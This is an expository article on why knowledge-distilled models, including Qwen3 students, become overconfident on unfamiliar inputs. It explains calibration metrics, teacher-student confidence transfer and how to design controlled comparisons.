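# Overconfidence in distilled models on unfamiliar inputs

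## Distillation, confidence and unfamiliar inputs

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher is usually a larger model or an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. The usual aim is a student that keeps most of the teacher's accuracy but needs much less computation to run. However, a student that imitates its teacher well on familiar inputs can be far too confident on unfamiliar ones, which makes it harder for users to know how far to trust each answer.

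Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter language model, is a student of this kind. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), its developers trained it first on the outputs of larger models and then on the probabilities that a larger model gave to each piece of text. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked it 1,000 questions from each of several fact quizzes and had it state a confidence from 1 to 100 with every answer. It answered 73% of the questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, and 7% on SimpleQA-Verified, a much harder one. Its confidence fell far less than its accuracy, and the average gap between them grew from 18 percentage points to 66. In one example from the paper, the model gave York instead of Glasgow as the first UK city to be European City of Culture, in 1990, with a confidence of 85.

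These figures measure overconfidence, but attributing it to distillation requires comparing the distilled model with its teacher and with a model of the same size trained without a teacher.

### How a student learns from a teacher

The name "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible answer. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities q that sum to one:

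qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly.

Ordinary training gives a model one correct answer per example, while distillation gives it the teacher's whole probability distribution, called the soft target, for each input in a transfer set. Hinton and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a photograph of a BMW. A good classifier gives "garbage truck" a very small probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot", and that ratio carries information about how the classifier generalizes. With hypothetical logits of 8, 4 and 0 for car, truck and carrot, a standard softmax makes truck about 55 times as probable as carrot.

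| Training target | Car | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Teacher at T = 1 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| Teacher at T = 4 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Teacher at T = 20 | 40.2% | 32.9% | 26.9% |

At T = 1, the difference between the probabilities of truck and carrot is too small to affect training much. At T = 4 it has a real effect, and at T = 20 the three classes have nearly equal probabilities.

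A student trained on softer targets can still be as confident as its teacher, because it trains at the same high temperature used to soften them and returns to T = 1 in use. A student that matched the T = 4 row exactly would have the teacher's logits, up to a constant, so at T = 1 it would put 98.2% on "car", just as the teacher does, whether or not that confidence is justified.

The usual loss, the quantity that training minimizes, mixes the teacher's targets with the true labels where these exist:

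L = α · L_true + (1 − α) · L_soft, with L_soft = −T² Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

Here p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T, L_true is the negative logarithm of the probability the student assigns to the correct answer at temperature 1, and α sets the relative weight of the two losses. The factor T² compensates for the training signal from the soft targets shrinking as 1/T². Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the true labels than on the soft targets.

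Hinton and colleagues' first tests involved unfamiliar inputs. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a large network (the teacher) made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one (the student) made 146. Training the student with the teacher's soft targets at T = 20 cut its errors to 74. The teacher had trained on digits shifted by up to two pixels, and the student gained some of the benefit although its transfer set had no shifted digits. The researchers then removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student got 133 of the 1,010 test threes wrong, mostly because its bias for "3", a constant added to the logit, was much too low. Raising the bias cut the errors on threes to 14, though this figure is optimistic because they tuned the bias on the test set. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for other digits, but before the correction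 it gave "3" too little probability.

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each step is a classification over the whole vocabulary, so the same loss applies at every position. In the simplest variant, the student trains on answers written by the teacher, and every token serves as a hard label. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) describes this as a single-sample approximation to matching the teacher's distribution. It can hide much of the teacher's uncertainty. A teacher that gives Glasgow 60% and York 40% writes only one of them, so the student gets the same label it would get from a teacher that was certain. The split would show only if the teacher's answer to the same question were sampled repeatedly.

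Developers who can read the teacher's token probabilities can use them as soft targets at each position. The student still trains on text it did not write, though, and in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) treats this mismatch as the central problem. On-policy distillation addresses it by having the student write the answer and the teacher score it token by token. The teacher may be the same model with the correct answer or some feedback added to its prompt. Researchers call such a teacher privileged because the student will not have that information in use. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) treats the source of the text and the measure of disagreement between teacher and student as separate choices. The measure is usually forward KL, which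 penalizes the student for missing outputs that are likely under the teacher, or reverse KL, which penalizes it for favoring outputs that are unlikely under the teacher.

None of these methods guarantees a close copy. Fidelity, which is distinct from accuracy, is the degree to which a student's predictions match its teacher's. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured it both as the share of inputs on which the two models choose the same answer and as the KL divergence between their full distributions. When they distilled a small digit classifier into an identical network, with a large enough transfer set, the two agreed on more than 99% of test images. With a larger network and the 100 object categories of CIFAR-100, agreement was far lower, even though the student had the same design as the teacher and could in principle have reproduced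 it. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports the same shortfall, together with a strong correlation between fidelity and the gain from distillation. A student's confidence on new inputs therefore has to be measured directly, because it cannot be inferred from the teacher's.

### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the probability that a model assigns to its chosen answer. Researchers can calculate it from the model's output probabilities, for example by averaging the probabilities of the tokens in a language model's answer, or they can have the model write a number, as Qwen3-14B did with its 85 for York. The two measures can differ. On the three quizzes that Xi and colleagues used to test beyond TriviaQA, the token probabilities were 70 points away from accuracy on average, while the stated numbers were 54 points away.

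A model is calibrated on a set of inputs if its confidence agrees with the share of its answers that are right. Among the answers it gives at 80%, four in five should be correct:

P(correct | confidence = c) = c

Calibration depends on both the model and the inputs, so a model can be well calibrated on one quiz and badly calibrated on the next. A single answer is little evidence either way. A calibrated model will be wrong on 15 of every 100 answers that it gives at 85% confidence, and the York answer could have been one of those. The evidence that Qwen3-14B is poorly calibrated comes from its results on all of SimpleQA-Verified. Expected calibration error, the average distance quoted above, counts both overconfidence and underconfidence. The overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, shows the direction of the error and is positive when the model is too confident.

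### Three kinds of unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those in the student's training. The term covers situations that call for quite different levels of confidence.

Some unfamiliar inputs present a familiar task in a new form, such as an off-center digit or a multiple-choice exam with ten options instead of the four the student is used to. These inputs still have a right answer, and the student's skill partly carries over. Its mean confidence should match its remaining accuracy, so if accuracy falls from 95% to 70%, mean confidence should also fall to 70%. Calibration sometimes worsens only modestly under this kind of change. When Xi and colleagues moved Qwen3-14B from the exam set MMLU to MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the calibration error of its stated confidence rose from 8.5 to 12.7 points.

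In other cases no available answer is correct, as when a digit classifier receives the letter K. Accuracy is zero whatever the model chooses, so perfect calibration would require zero confidence. This is impossible with softmax, because ten probabilities that sum to one must include at least one of 10% or more. The sensible target is a distribution as even as possible or, where the system allows it, no answer. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, describes a way to train for this directly by adding unlabeled out-of-distribution examples and maximizing the model's uncertainty on them. The thesis treats this goal as partly in conflict with good calibration on ordinary inputs, and adds a mechanism for declining some inputs to reconcile the two.

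A student may also face questions whose answers it never learned, though the teacher may well know them. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) define the right confidence for a question x as the student's own success rate, the probability that an answer it generates from x alone is correct. If the student gets a question right in one attempt out of twenty, its confidence should be 5%, even if the teacher is justifiably 95% confident on the same question. A student can therefore become overconfident by copying a perfectly calibrated teacher. Overconfidence is worse when a model has learned a false answer than when it simply doesn't know the right one. Xi and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders and looked at cases where the model chose the same wrong answer every time. Average confidence in those cases stayed between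 65% and 89% under every method they tried, including one that uses the model's internal activations.

### Three meanings of "overconfidence transfer"

"Overconfidence in distilled models" can mean that the student copies the teacher's excess confidence, that training itself adds confidence, or that the student doesn't learn the teacher's uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs. All three may occur in the same model. They are worth distinguishing because fixing one may not fix the others.

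A student can copy overconfidence only from a teacher that is itself overconfident. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), the teacher had a mean confidence of 74.5% and an accuracy of 44.7%, and its student had 48% and 26.6%. This alone is weak evidence of copying, since a student of that size might have been just as overconfident without a teacher. Stronger evidence comes from a student trained on soft targets from a small, well-calibrated classifier that read the teacher's internal activations. That student had a mean confidence of 35.5% and an accuracy of 29.4%, so the gap shrank from about 21 points to 6. Students can also copy good calibration. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026), the student of one strong, well-calibrated image classifier closely matched it in both accuracy and calibration. The remedy for copied overconfidence is to correct the targets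 before the student trains on them. Raising the temperature may not be enough. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) argues that an overconfident teacher's targets can stay too sharp even after softening and pass its errors on to the student.

Distillation can make a student overconfident even when the teacher's confidence is justified. A privileged teacher has the solution in its prompt, so near-certainty is appropriate for it, but not for a student that learns to state the same confidence without the solution. Testing whether training added the overconfidence requires comparing the same model's confidence and accuracy before and after distillation. On science questions, Zhang and colleagues measured a stated confidence of 89.7% and an accuracy of 31.0% for Qwen3-8B, a smaller model in the same family as Qwen3-14B. After one method of distillation from a privileged teacher, the figures were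 97.2% and 49.1%. The overconfidence gap fell from 59 points to 48 because accuracy rose more than confidence. Most of the excess confidence was present before this round of training, which does not fit well with the paper's claim that such training is the root of the problem. Recalibrating a privileged teacher would not help, because its confidence is already appropriate given its prompt. The fix has to change the loss or the confidence target, for example by replacing the teacher's stated confidence with the student's measured success rate.

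A student can fail to learn its teacher's doubt because the transfer set doesn't cover the inputs on which the teacher is unsure. A teacher may spread its probability widely when shown the letter K, but if the transfer set holds only digits, no term in the loss depends on what the student does with letters. Testing for this requires running both models on the same unfamiliar inputs, since close agreement on the transfer set does not show how the student behaves outside it. Existing comparisons mostly show only that calibration can be lost in distillation. Huang plots accuracy against confidence for a large teacher and a small student and finds that distillation does not necessarily preserve calibration. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with an 8-billion-parameter student on two sets of difficult exam questions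 and finds that the student does not reproduce the way its teacher expresses confidence. The natural remedy is a wider transfer set that includes inputs on which the teacher is unsure and provides the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. Correcting the teacher's existing targets would do little for the letter K, because the student has no target for it.

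## How to measure misplaced confidence and trace it to distillation

Different ways of comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy can rank the same two models in opposite orders. None of them alone shows where excess confidence came from.

### Measures of calibration

Suppose a model answers 20 questions (the numbers are invented). It gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets seven of them right. It gives the other ten at 20% confidence and gets three right. Let cᵢ be its confidence in answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The overconfidence gap is the average difference:

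Gap = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)

Mean confidence is 55% and accuracy is 50%, so the gap is only 5 points because two larger errors partly cancel. The model is 20 points overconfident on the first ten answers and 10 points underconfident on the rest. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that a related measure, the ratio of expected to observed outcomes, has the same weakness.

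Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents errors in different groups from canceling. It sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the size of the error in each:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, and accₘ and confₘ are the group's accuracy and mean confidence. With one group at 90% and one at 20%, ECE is half of 20 plus half of 10, or 15 points. ECE is never smaller than the size of the gap, and the two are equal only when no group's error offsets another's. Zhang and colleagues found that before distillation, Qwen3-8B's ECE on science questions equaled the gap, so the model was not underconfident in any group.

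The Brier score squares the error on each answer, so it needs no groups:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. The example comes to 0.235, and lower is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, is also a proper scoring rule. It has no upper limit, so a few confident errors can dominate it. Li and Hoiem, in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, therefore limit probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999 before computing it. They also take the square root of the Brier score, so their 0.352 for one set of unfamiliar photographs corresponds to about 0.12 on the scale used here. Other papers sum the squared errors over every possible answer,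 so Brier scores from different papers are often not comparable.

A good Brier score can also come from accuracy alone. A model that is right 90% of the time and always claims 100% confidence scores 0.10, which is better than the 0.25 scored by a perfectly calibrated model that is right half the time and always claims 50%. So a teacher will often have a better Brier score than its student even when the student is better calibrated.

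Li and Hoiem also introduce E99, the error rate among answers given with at least 99% confidence, to measure the most dangerous errors. For a calibrated model, E99 should be below 1%.

### Ranking measures

Someone who wants to know which answers to check needs the model to be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with half credit for ties:

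AUROC = P(c₊ > c₋) + ½ · P(c₊ = c₋)

The example has ten right answers and ten wrong ones, which make 100 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 49 pairs, lower confidence in 9, and equal confidence in 42. AUROC gives half credit for ties, so it is 0.70. Strict pairwise ranking, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, gives no credit for ties, so it is 0.49.

| Confidence in the same 20 answers (invented) | Gap | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Strict ranking |
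|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on ten, 20% on ten | 5 points | 15 points | 0.235 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 50% on all | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 100% on all | 50 points | 50 points | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0 |

A model that always reports 100% confidence ties on every pair of correct and incorrect answers. AUROC gives half credit for ties, so the model scores 0.5, the same as if it assigned confidence at random. The strict ranking score gives no credit for ties, so the model scores zero. Zhang and colleagues argue that an AUROC of 0.5 can hide a complete loss of useful information. After one form of distillation, Qwen3-8B had a mean confidence of 99.6% on tool-use tasks and a strict ranking score of 0.085.

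The strict measure is also lower when a model uses a coarse confidence scale. In the example, it is much lower than AUROC only because the model uses two levels of confidence. Reporting both is best, since the difference between them is exactly half the share of ties. Neither measure detects overconfidence. If the model's confidence levels had been 99% and 98% instead of 90% and 20%, both ranking scores would not change, but the gap between confidence and accuracy would be 48.5 points.

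### Inputs with no correct answer

When a digit classifier receives letters, the gap and ECE both reduce to mean confidence, and the ranking measures have no right answers to compare with the wrong ones. Li and Hoiem leave such inputs out of their tests, giving the example of a pizza shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. The useful question here is how widely the model spreads its probability, which entropy measures:

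H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

With ten digits, entropy ranges from 0, when one digit has all the probability, to ln 10 (about 2.30), when all ten are equally likely. A model that gives 99% to one digit and divides the rest equally among the other nine has an entropy of about 0.08.

An entropy histogram counts how many inputs fall at each level of entropy. For a good digit classifier, the histogram for digits should peak near 0 and the one for letters near 2.30. If the letters also cluster near 0, the model is overconfident on them. Mean entropy can hide some of this overconfidence, because a mean of 1.15 could come from moderate uncertainty about every letter, or from complete uncertainty about half of them and near-certainty about the other half. Plotting histograms for the teacher and the student on the same letters shows whether the student has learned to reproduce the teacher's uncertainty.

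Detection scores measure how well entropy or confidence separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. AUROC can also be used here, as the probability that a random letter has higher entropy than a random digit. Another common score is the share of letters accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of digits. However, these scores depend only on how inputs rank. A model that gives 99.9% confidence to every digit and 99% to every letter separates them perfectly but is still far too confident about the letters, as the histogram would show.

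The same situation arises with language models when a question has a false premise. Entropy over tokens is harder to interpret here, because it can be high when the same answer could be worded in several ways. One alternative is to sample several answers and check whether they agree in meaning, though this multiplies the computation for each question by the number of samples.

### Good scores without useful confidence

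ECE depends on how the researcher groups the answers. Putting all 20 answers in the example into one group gives an ECE of 5 points instead of 15. If the 20 confidences differed very slightly and each answer had its own group, ECE would be 36 points, because the accuracy of a single answer is either 0% or 100%. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) use 21 groups of equal width in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, while Li and Hoiem use ten groups with equal numbers of answers. Two ECE figures are comparable only if the grouping and the number of test questions are similar.

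A constant guess can also beat a more informative model, as the second row of the table shows. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example where even a perfect forecaster scores worse than a constant guess. Each event has its own true probability, drawn uniformly from between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who reports every probability exactly almost never repeats a number, so each forecast is its own group and ECE is at least 33 points. A forecaster who always says 50% has an ECE close to zero on a large sample. Wider groups would shrink this penalty, but Hartline and colleagues prove that under every calibration measure known before theirs, replacing a set of forecasts with their average never makes the score worse.

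Their alternative splits the forecasts into two groups at a cutoff, squares the total error in each group and averages the result over all possible cutoffs. Its expected value is lowest only when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. It applies to yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a model's answer is right.

The problem also arises with real models. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) took an image classifier with 85.14% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. They kept its answers but replaced every confidence with the same number, the classifier's accuracy on 10,000 separate images. On the other 40,000 images, ECE fell from 9.42 points to 0.18, whereas temperature scaling, a standard correction, only reduced it to 2.59. Accuracy was the same in all three cases. The constant confidence could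 not distinguish good answers from bad, and the proper scoring rules got worse, with the Brier score rising from 0.227 to 0.275 and log loss more than doubling. Chidambaram and Ge recommend always reporting a proper scoring rule beside ECE, and they note that AUROC would also detect the problem.

*TCE* (2023) points out that calibration errors also tend to look small when the outcome of interest is rare, as in fraud detection. If 1% of transactions are fraudulent, a detector that gives every transaction a zero probability of fraud has a calibration error of only 1 percentage point.

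### Measures under distribution shift

According to *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), most research on calibration methods has tested them on data from the same source as their tuning data. Unfamiliar inputs also make calibration scores harder to interpret, because a score can change when only the mix of inputs has changed.

In the 20-answer example, suppose that on unfamiliar questions the model's 90% answers are still right 70% of the time and its 20% answers 30% of the time, but it now gives nine answers in ten at 90%. The gap rises from 5 points to 17 and ECE from 15 to 19, although accuracy at each confidence level is unchanged. The increase is real for someone who depends on the model's answers to these questions, but it doesn't mean that the model's confidence has become less reliable at any given level. Plotting accuracy against confidence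 separately for familiar and unfamiliar inputs distinguishes a drop in accuracy at a given confidence level from a shift toward high-confidence answers.

Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025), in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, tested this in a simulation. Their model had the right probability at the center of the input range and was too extreme on either side. Halfway to the edge, it gave 92% where the true probability was 62%. Moving the inputs along the range made ECE vary widely, although neither the model nor the true probabilities had changed. They propose another measure, which uses a similarity function called a kernel to compare the model's predictions with the outcomes at each given prediction. This measure stayed almost constant in the simulation. On small samples of CIFAR-10 images, it put four models in the right order in 700 of 1,000 trials. It is useful for ranking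 models, but its values don't translate into percentage points of excess confidence. Like ECE, it can also favor a model that makes constant guesses. On CIFAR-10, a model that gave all ten classes equal probability was only 10% accurate but got a perfect score on both measures, ahead of a network with 94% accuracy.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies language models that grade other models' answers across subject areas, addresses these problems by reporting the Brier score and log loss as its main results and ECE as a secondary check. The same order makes sense for distilled models, provided that researchers also report confidence and accuracy separately. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether a student's score worsened because the student became more confident or got more answers wrong.

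### Calibration against the truth and against the teacher

A student is calibrated against the truth if its confidence matches how often it is right, and calibrated against its teacher if its confidence matches how often it agrees with the teacher. Suppose a teacher gives its first choice a probability of 60% on each of 100 questions and is right on 60 of them. A student that copies the teacher's probabilities also has 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, so it is calibrated against the truth. But it picks the teacher's first choice every time, so it is 40 points underconfident when measured against the teacher. A student that learned only the teacher's first choices would give those choices 100%, which would make it calibrated against the teacher but 40 points overconfident against the truth.

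Busbridge and colleagues found this pattern in language models with 198 million parameters, whose teachers had an ECE of only 0.4 to 0.6 points. They also defined a version of ECE that replaces accuracy with the teacher's mean confidence in each group. Researchers can use it on unlabeled text, but it measures fidelity to the teacher rather than calibration.

### The three-model comparison

To show that distillation caused a student's overconfidence, researchers need to test the teacher, the student and an undistilled control on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The control is a model of the student's size and design, trained on the same data without a teacher. The figures below are invented.

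| Model | Familiar: confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Unfamiliar: confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 95% | 94% | 1 point | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Distilled student | 93% | 90% | 3 points | 85% | 45% | 40 points |
| Undistilled control | 92% | 88% | 4 points | 78% | 40% | 38 points |

All three models look well calibrated on familiar inputs, so a test on those alone would miss the problem. On unfamiliar inputs, the student's gap between confidence and accuracy is 30 points larger than the teacher's but only 2 points larger than the control's. A model of this size and design would have been almost as overconfident without a teacher, so distillation explains little of the student's 40-point gap, though a comparison with the teacher alone might suggest otherwise. If the control had a confidence of 52% and the same 40% accuracy, its gap would be 12 points, and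 distillation would account for 28 of the student's 40.

The student's gap between confidence and accuracy is 30 points wider than the teacher's. Its lower accuracy accounts for 25 of those points and its higher confidence for only 5. Even if the student had copied the teacher's 80% confidence, its gap would be 35 points. Compared with the control, distillation raised confidence by 7 points and accuracy by 5, so higher accuracy matched most of the added confidence.

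A difference of 2 points may also be due to chance. With 1,000 unfamiliar questions, the standard error of the difference between the two gaps is about 2.2 points if the models' errors are independent. Results also vary between training runs, so each model should be trained several times. Calibration results can be less stable than accuracy results. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared models for satellite and other geographic data after training on 75% and on 1% of the available examples. The rank correlation between the two conditions was 0.75 for accuracy and 0.28 for calibration, where 1 means an identical order.

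The comparison depends on choosing unfamiliar inputs carefully. Li and Hoiem divided existing image sets by an attribute. For example, they trained on some breeds of cats and dogs and tested on others. They kept the unfamiliar images out of every stage of training and tuning. In distillation, the teacher may have trained on inputs that are new to the student. Its better results on them would then reflect that training, not how it handles unfamiliar inputs.

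The control also needs the same treatment as the student, except for the teacher. On faces from unfamiliar age groups, Li and Hoiem's distilled student had an ECE 21% lower than an ordinary single model's, but they had allowed for a temperature correction only in the student. The correction alone cut the single model's ECE by 20%, so distillation accounts for almost none of the difference.

For a distilled language model, the same model trained on the same tasks without a teacher is a better control than the model before distillation, because comparing with the earlier model also picks up the effects of any extra training. Zhang and colleagues include such a control, trained by reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. On science questions, Qwen3-8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.9 points after reinforcement learning and 15.7 after distillation from a privileged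 teacher. For another model on tool-use tasks, however, the distilled version was worse.

If the student's gap is clearly larger than the control's, researchers can test whether the student copied its teacher's misplaced confidence. They correct the teacher's confidence without changing its answers, then train a new student in the same way. If the new student's gap is no larger than the control's, the first student had copied its teacher. If the gap is still large, the cause is more likely the loss or the training data.

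## Students that copy an overconfident teacher

A teacher trained on single correct labels tends to become overconfident, and a student trained on its soft targets can become overconfident too. Calibrating the teacher first usually helps, but it doesn't guarantee a calibrated student, because the student may copy the teacher's confidence while being less accurate than the teacher.

### Why ordinary training makes teachers overconfident

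Ordinary training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the labeled answer. This loss would be zero only at 100%, which softmax approaches but never reaches. Suppose a three-class classifier, shown a training photograph labeled "cat", has a logit of 4 for "cat" and 0 for each of the other classes. It gives "cat" a probability of 96.5%, for a loss of 0.036. Doubling the logits leaves its answer unchanged but raises the probability to 99.9% and cuts the loss to 0.0007. A network that already classifies its training images correctly can therefore keep reducing its loss by enlarging its logits. On new images, where some of its answers are wrong, the larger logits make it overconfident.

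The loss doesn't always reward overconfidence. If the training set held many copies of one ambiguous photograph, 80% of them labeled "cat", 15% "dog" and 5% "truck", the loss would be lowest when the model gave exactly those probabilities. But most training images have one label each, and a large network can fit every image separately. Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisit the Essence of Distilling Knowledge through Calibration*, use the same three probabilities to show how a model trained on single labels tends toward 100% for "cat" instead.

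### How soft targets pass on the excess

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, split an overconfident teacher's target p into a calibrated part and an excess that all goes to the labeled answer:

p = (1 − k) · p_cal + k · y

Here y gives the labeled answer 100%, and k, between 0 and 1, is the size of the excess. With α again as the weight on the true labels, and leaving temperature aside, the student's loss becomes:

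L = −[α + (1 − α)k] Σᵢ yᵢ log qᵢ − (1 − α)(1 − k) Σᵢ p_cal,ᵢ log qᵢ

The teacher's excess confidence acts as extra weight on the single label. Kim and colleagues set α, the weight on the label, to 0.1 on CIFAR-100. If excess confidence makes up half of the teacher's output (k = 0.5), the effective weight on the label rises to 0.55, leaving 0.45 for the calibrated part. If k is close to 1, training is nearly the same as training on labels alone.

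This implies that where the teacher is right, its overconfidence can cancel the benefit of soft targets but can't make them more extreme than the hard labels. When the teacher is confidently wrong about a training example, the targets put too much probability on a wrong answer, and the student learns both the error and the confidence.

### The calibration-transfer theorem

*Calibration Transfer via Knowledge Distillation* (Hebbalaguppe, Baranwal and colleagues, 2024) offers a proof that calibrated teachers produce calibrated students. The proof covers classification into two classes when the teacher and student are both linear, meaning that each computes its logit as a weighted sum of the input features. Let tᵢ and sᵢ be the probabilities that the teacher and student give to the positive class for training example i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the example is positive and 0 if not.

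The proof, which Hebbalaguppe and colleagues give in the *Supplementary Material* to the paper, starts from how the soft-target loss changes with the student's logit. At a high temperature, they approximate this slope as sᵢ − tᵢ. The slope of the ordinary loss is sᵢ − yᵢ. Training stops when the weighted slopes cancel, which happens if the student's probability is a mixture of the teacher's probability and the label:

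sᵢ = (1 − α) tᵢ + α yᵢ

Subtracting the label from both sides and adding up the examples gives the theorem:

Σᵢ (sᵢ − yᵢ) = (1 − α) · Σᵢ (tᵢ − yᵢ)

If the teacher's probabilities add up to the number of positive examples, so do the student's. If the teacher's add up to 60 when only 50 examples are positive, and α is 0.1, the student's add up to 59. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues call a model calibrated when its probabilities add up to the number of positive examples, and they conclude that the student is calibrated if and only if the teacher is.

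The approximation in the proof is poor for confident models. It replaces the curve that turns a logit z into a probability with the straight line ½ + z/4. At a logit of 4, the true probability is 98%, but the line gives 150%. At a temperature of 1, the proof needs no approximation, because the slope is exactly sᵢ − tᵢ. The relation between the sums then extends beyond the linear models in the proof to any network that has an adjustable bias on its output and has reached a minimum of this loss.

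The criterion for calibration is a bigger problem, because it only requires the predicted probabilities to add up to the number of actual positives. If 30 of 100 emails are spam, a filter that ignores their content and gives every email a 30% probability of spam meets it. The criterion rules out an overall bias toward one class, but a badly overconfident model can still meet it. Suppose a model gives half of its examples a 90% probability of being positive and the other half 10%, when the true rates are 70% and 30%. The model is 20 points overconfident in every choice it makes, but its probabilities add up correctly because the errors in the two halves cancel.

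The sums also run over training examples. A teacher that has memorized its training set assigns nearly 100% probability to the correct label for almost every example, so it meets the criterion however overconfident it is on new inputs. The theorem is therefore little help in assessing the overconfidence that matters in use, and the argument for calibrating the teacher depends on experiments.

### Calibrated and uncalibrated teachers compared

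On CIFAR-100, Hebbalaguppe and colleagues distilled a WideResNet with 2.24 million parameters into one with 0.56 million, and also into MobileNetV2, which is about the teacher's size but has a different design. They calibrated the teacher with MDCA, which adds a training loss term comparing the model's average probability for each class in a batch of images with that class's share of the labels. The ordinary teacher had an accuracy of 74.4% and an ECE of 13.04 points, and the calibrated teacher had 74.2% and 1.57.

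| Training | Small WideResNet: accuracy | ECE (points) | MobileNetV2: accuracy | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistilled control | 70.0% | 11.16 | 66.1% | 7.76 |
| Student of ordinary teacher | 69.6% | 15.18 | 67.2% | 6.05 |
| Student of calibrated teacher | 71.1% | 0.98 | 68.7% | 1.52 |
| MDCA without a teacher | 68.5% | 1.35 | 67.0% | 1.61 |

The small WideResNet became worse calibrated than its control when it learned from the ordinary teacher. Its ECE was 4 points higher at almost the same accuracy, so the split into a calibrated part and an excess can't be the whole explanation. MobileNetV2, however, was slightly better calibrated than its control. Students of the calibrated teacher did much better in both cases.

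Comparing the ECEs of 11.16 and 0.98 overstates the effect of distillation. Training the small network with MDCA and no teacher reduced its ECE to 1.35. The gap between 1.35 and 0.98 is small enough that it could come from the researchers' search over temperatures and loss weights. The calibrated teacher had a clearer benefit for accuracy, which was 2.6 points higher than with MDCA alone.

Comparing teachers gives better evidence that students copy calibration. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues distilled the small WideResNet from six versions of the same teacher, each trained with a different loss or form of data augmentation. The students ranked in exactly the same order by ECE as their teachers. The worst teacher had an ECE of 13.04 points and its student 15.18, while the best teacher had 1.57 and its student 0.98. The match was looser for MobileNetV2. However, these training methods change more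 than a teacher's confidence, so confidence may not be the only cause.

Kim and colleagues ran a cleaner test by dividing a trained teacher's logits by 1.5, which lowers its confidence without changing any of its answers. They reported overconfident and underconfident errors separately. Subtracting the underconfident error from the overconfident error gives the overconfidence gap, and adding that gap to accuracy gives the mean confidence in this table.

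| Teacher and student on CIFAR-100 | Teacher: confidence | Accuracy | Student: confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet pair, original teacher | 86.8% | 75.6% | 86.5% | 75.3% |
| WideResNet pair, softened teacher | 77.5% | 75.6% | 78.0% | 75.9% |
| ResNet to ShuffleNet, original teacher | 88.7% | 79.4% | 89.6% | 72.7% |
| ResNet to ShuffleNet, softened teacher | 78.8% | 79.4% | 81.9% | 73.7% |

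In every row, the student's mean confidence is within about 3 points of its teacher's and falls when the teacher's falls, which is strong evidence of copying. In the WideResNet pair, where teacher and student are about equally accurate, softening the teacher removed most of the student's overconfidence. The ShuffleNet student was still 8 points overconfident after learning from a teacher that was, on average, slightly underconfident, because it came close to the teacher's confidence but was less accurate. A student less accurate than its teacher would need softer targets than those that calibrate the teacher.

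Kim and colleagues show that students copied the teacher's confidence, but they don't report calibration for students trained without a teacher, so their results don't establish whether distillation made calibration worse.

### When an overconfident teacher improves calibration

Soft targets can also act as a regularizer, keeping the student from fitting its training data too closely. Even an overconfident teacher usually gives its top class less than the 100% probability that a hard label assigns. On this view, a student can be better calibrated than an undistilled control, and even better calibrated than its teacher.

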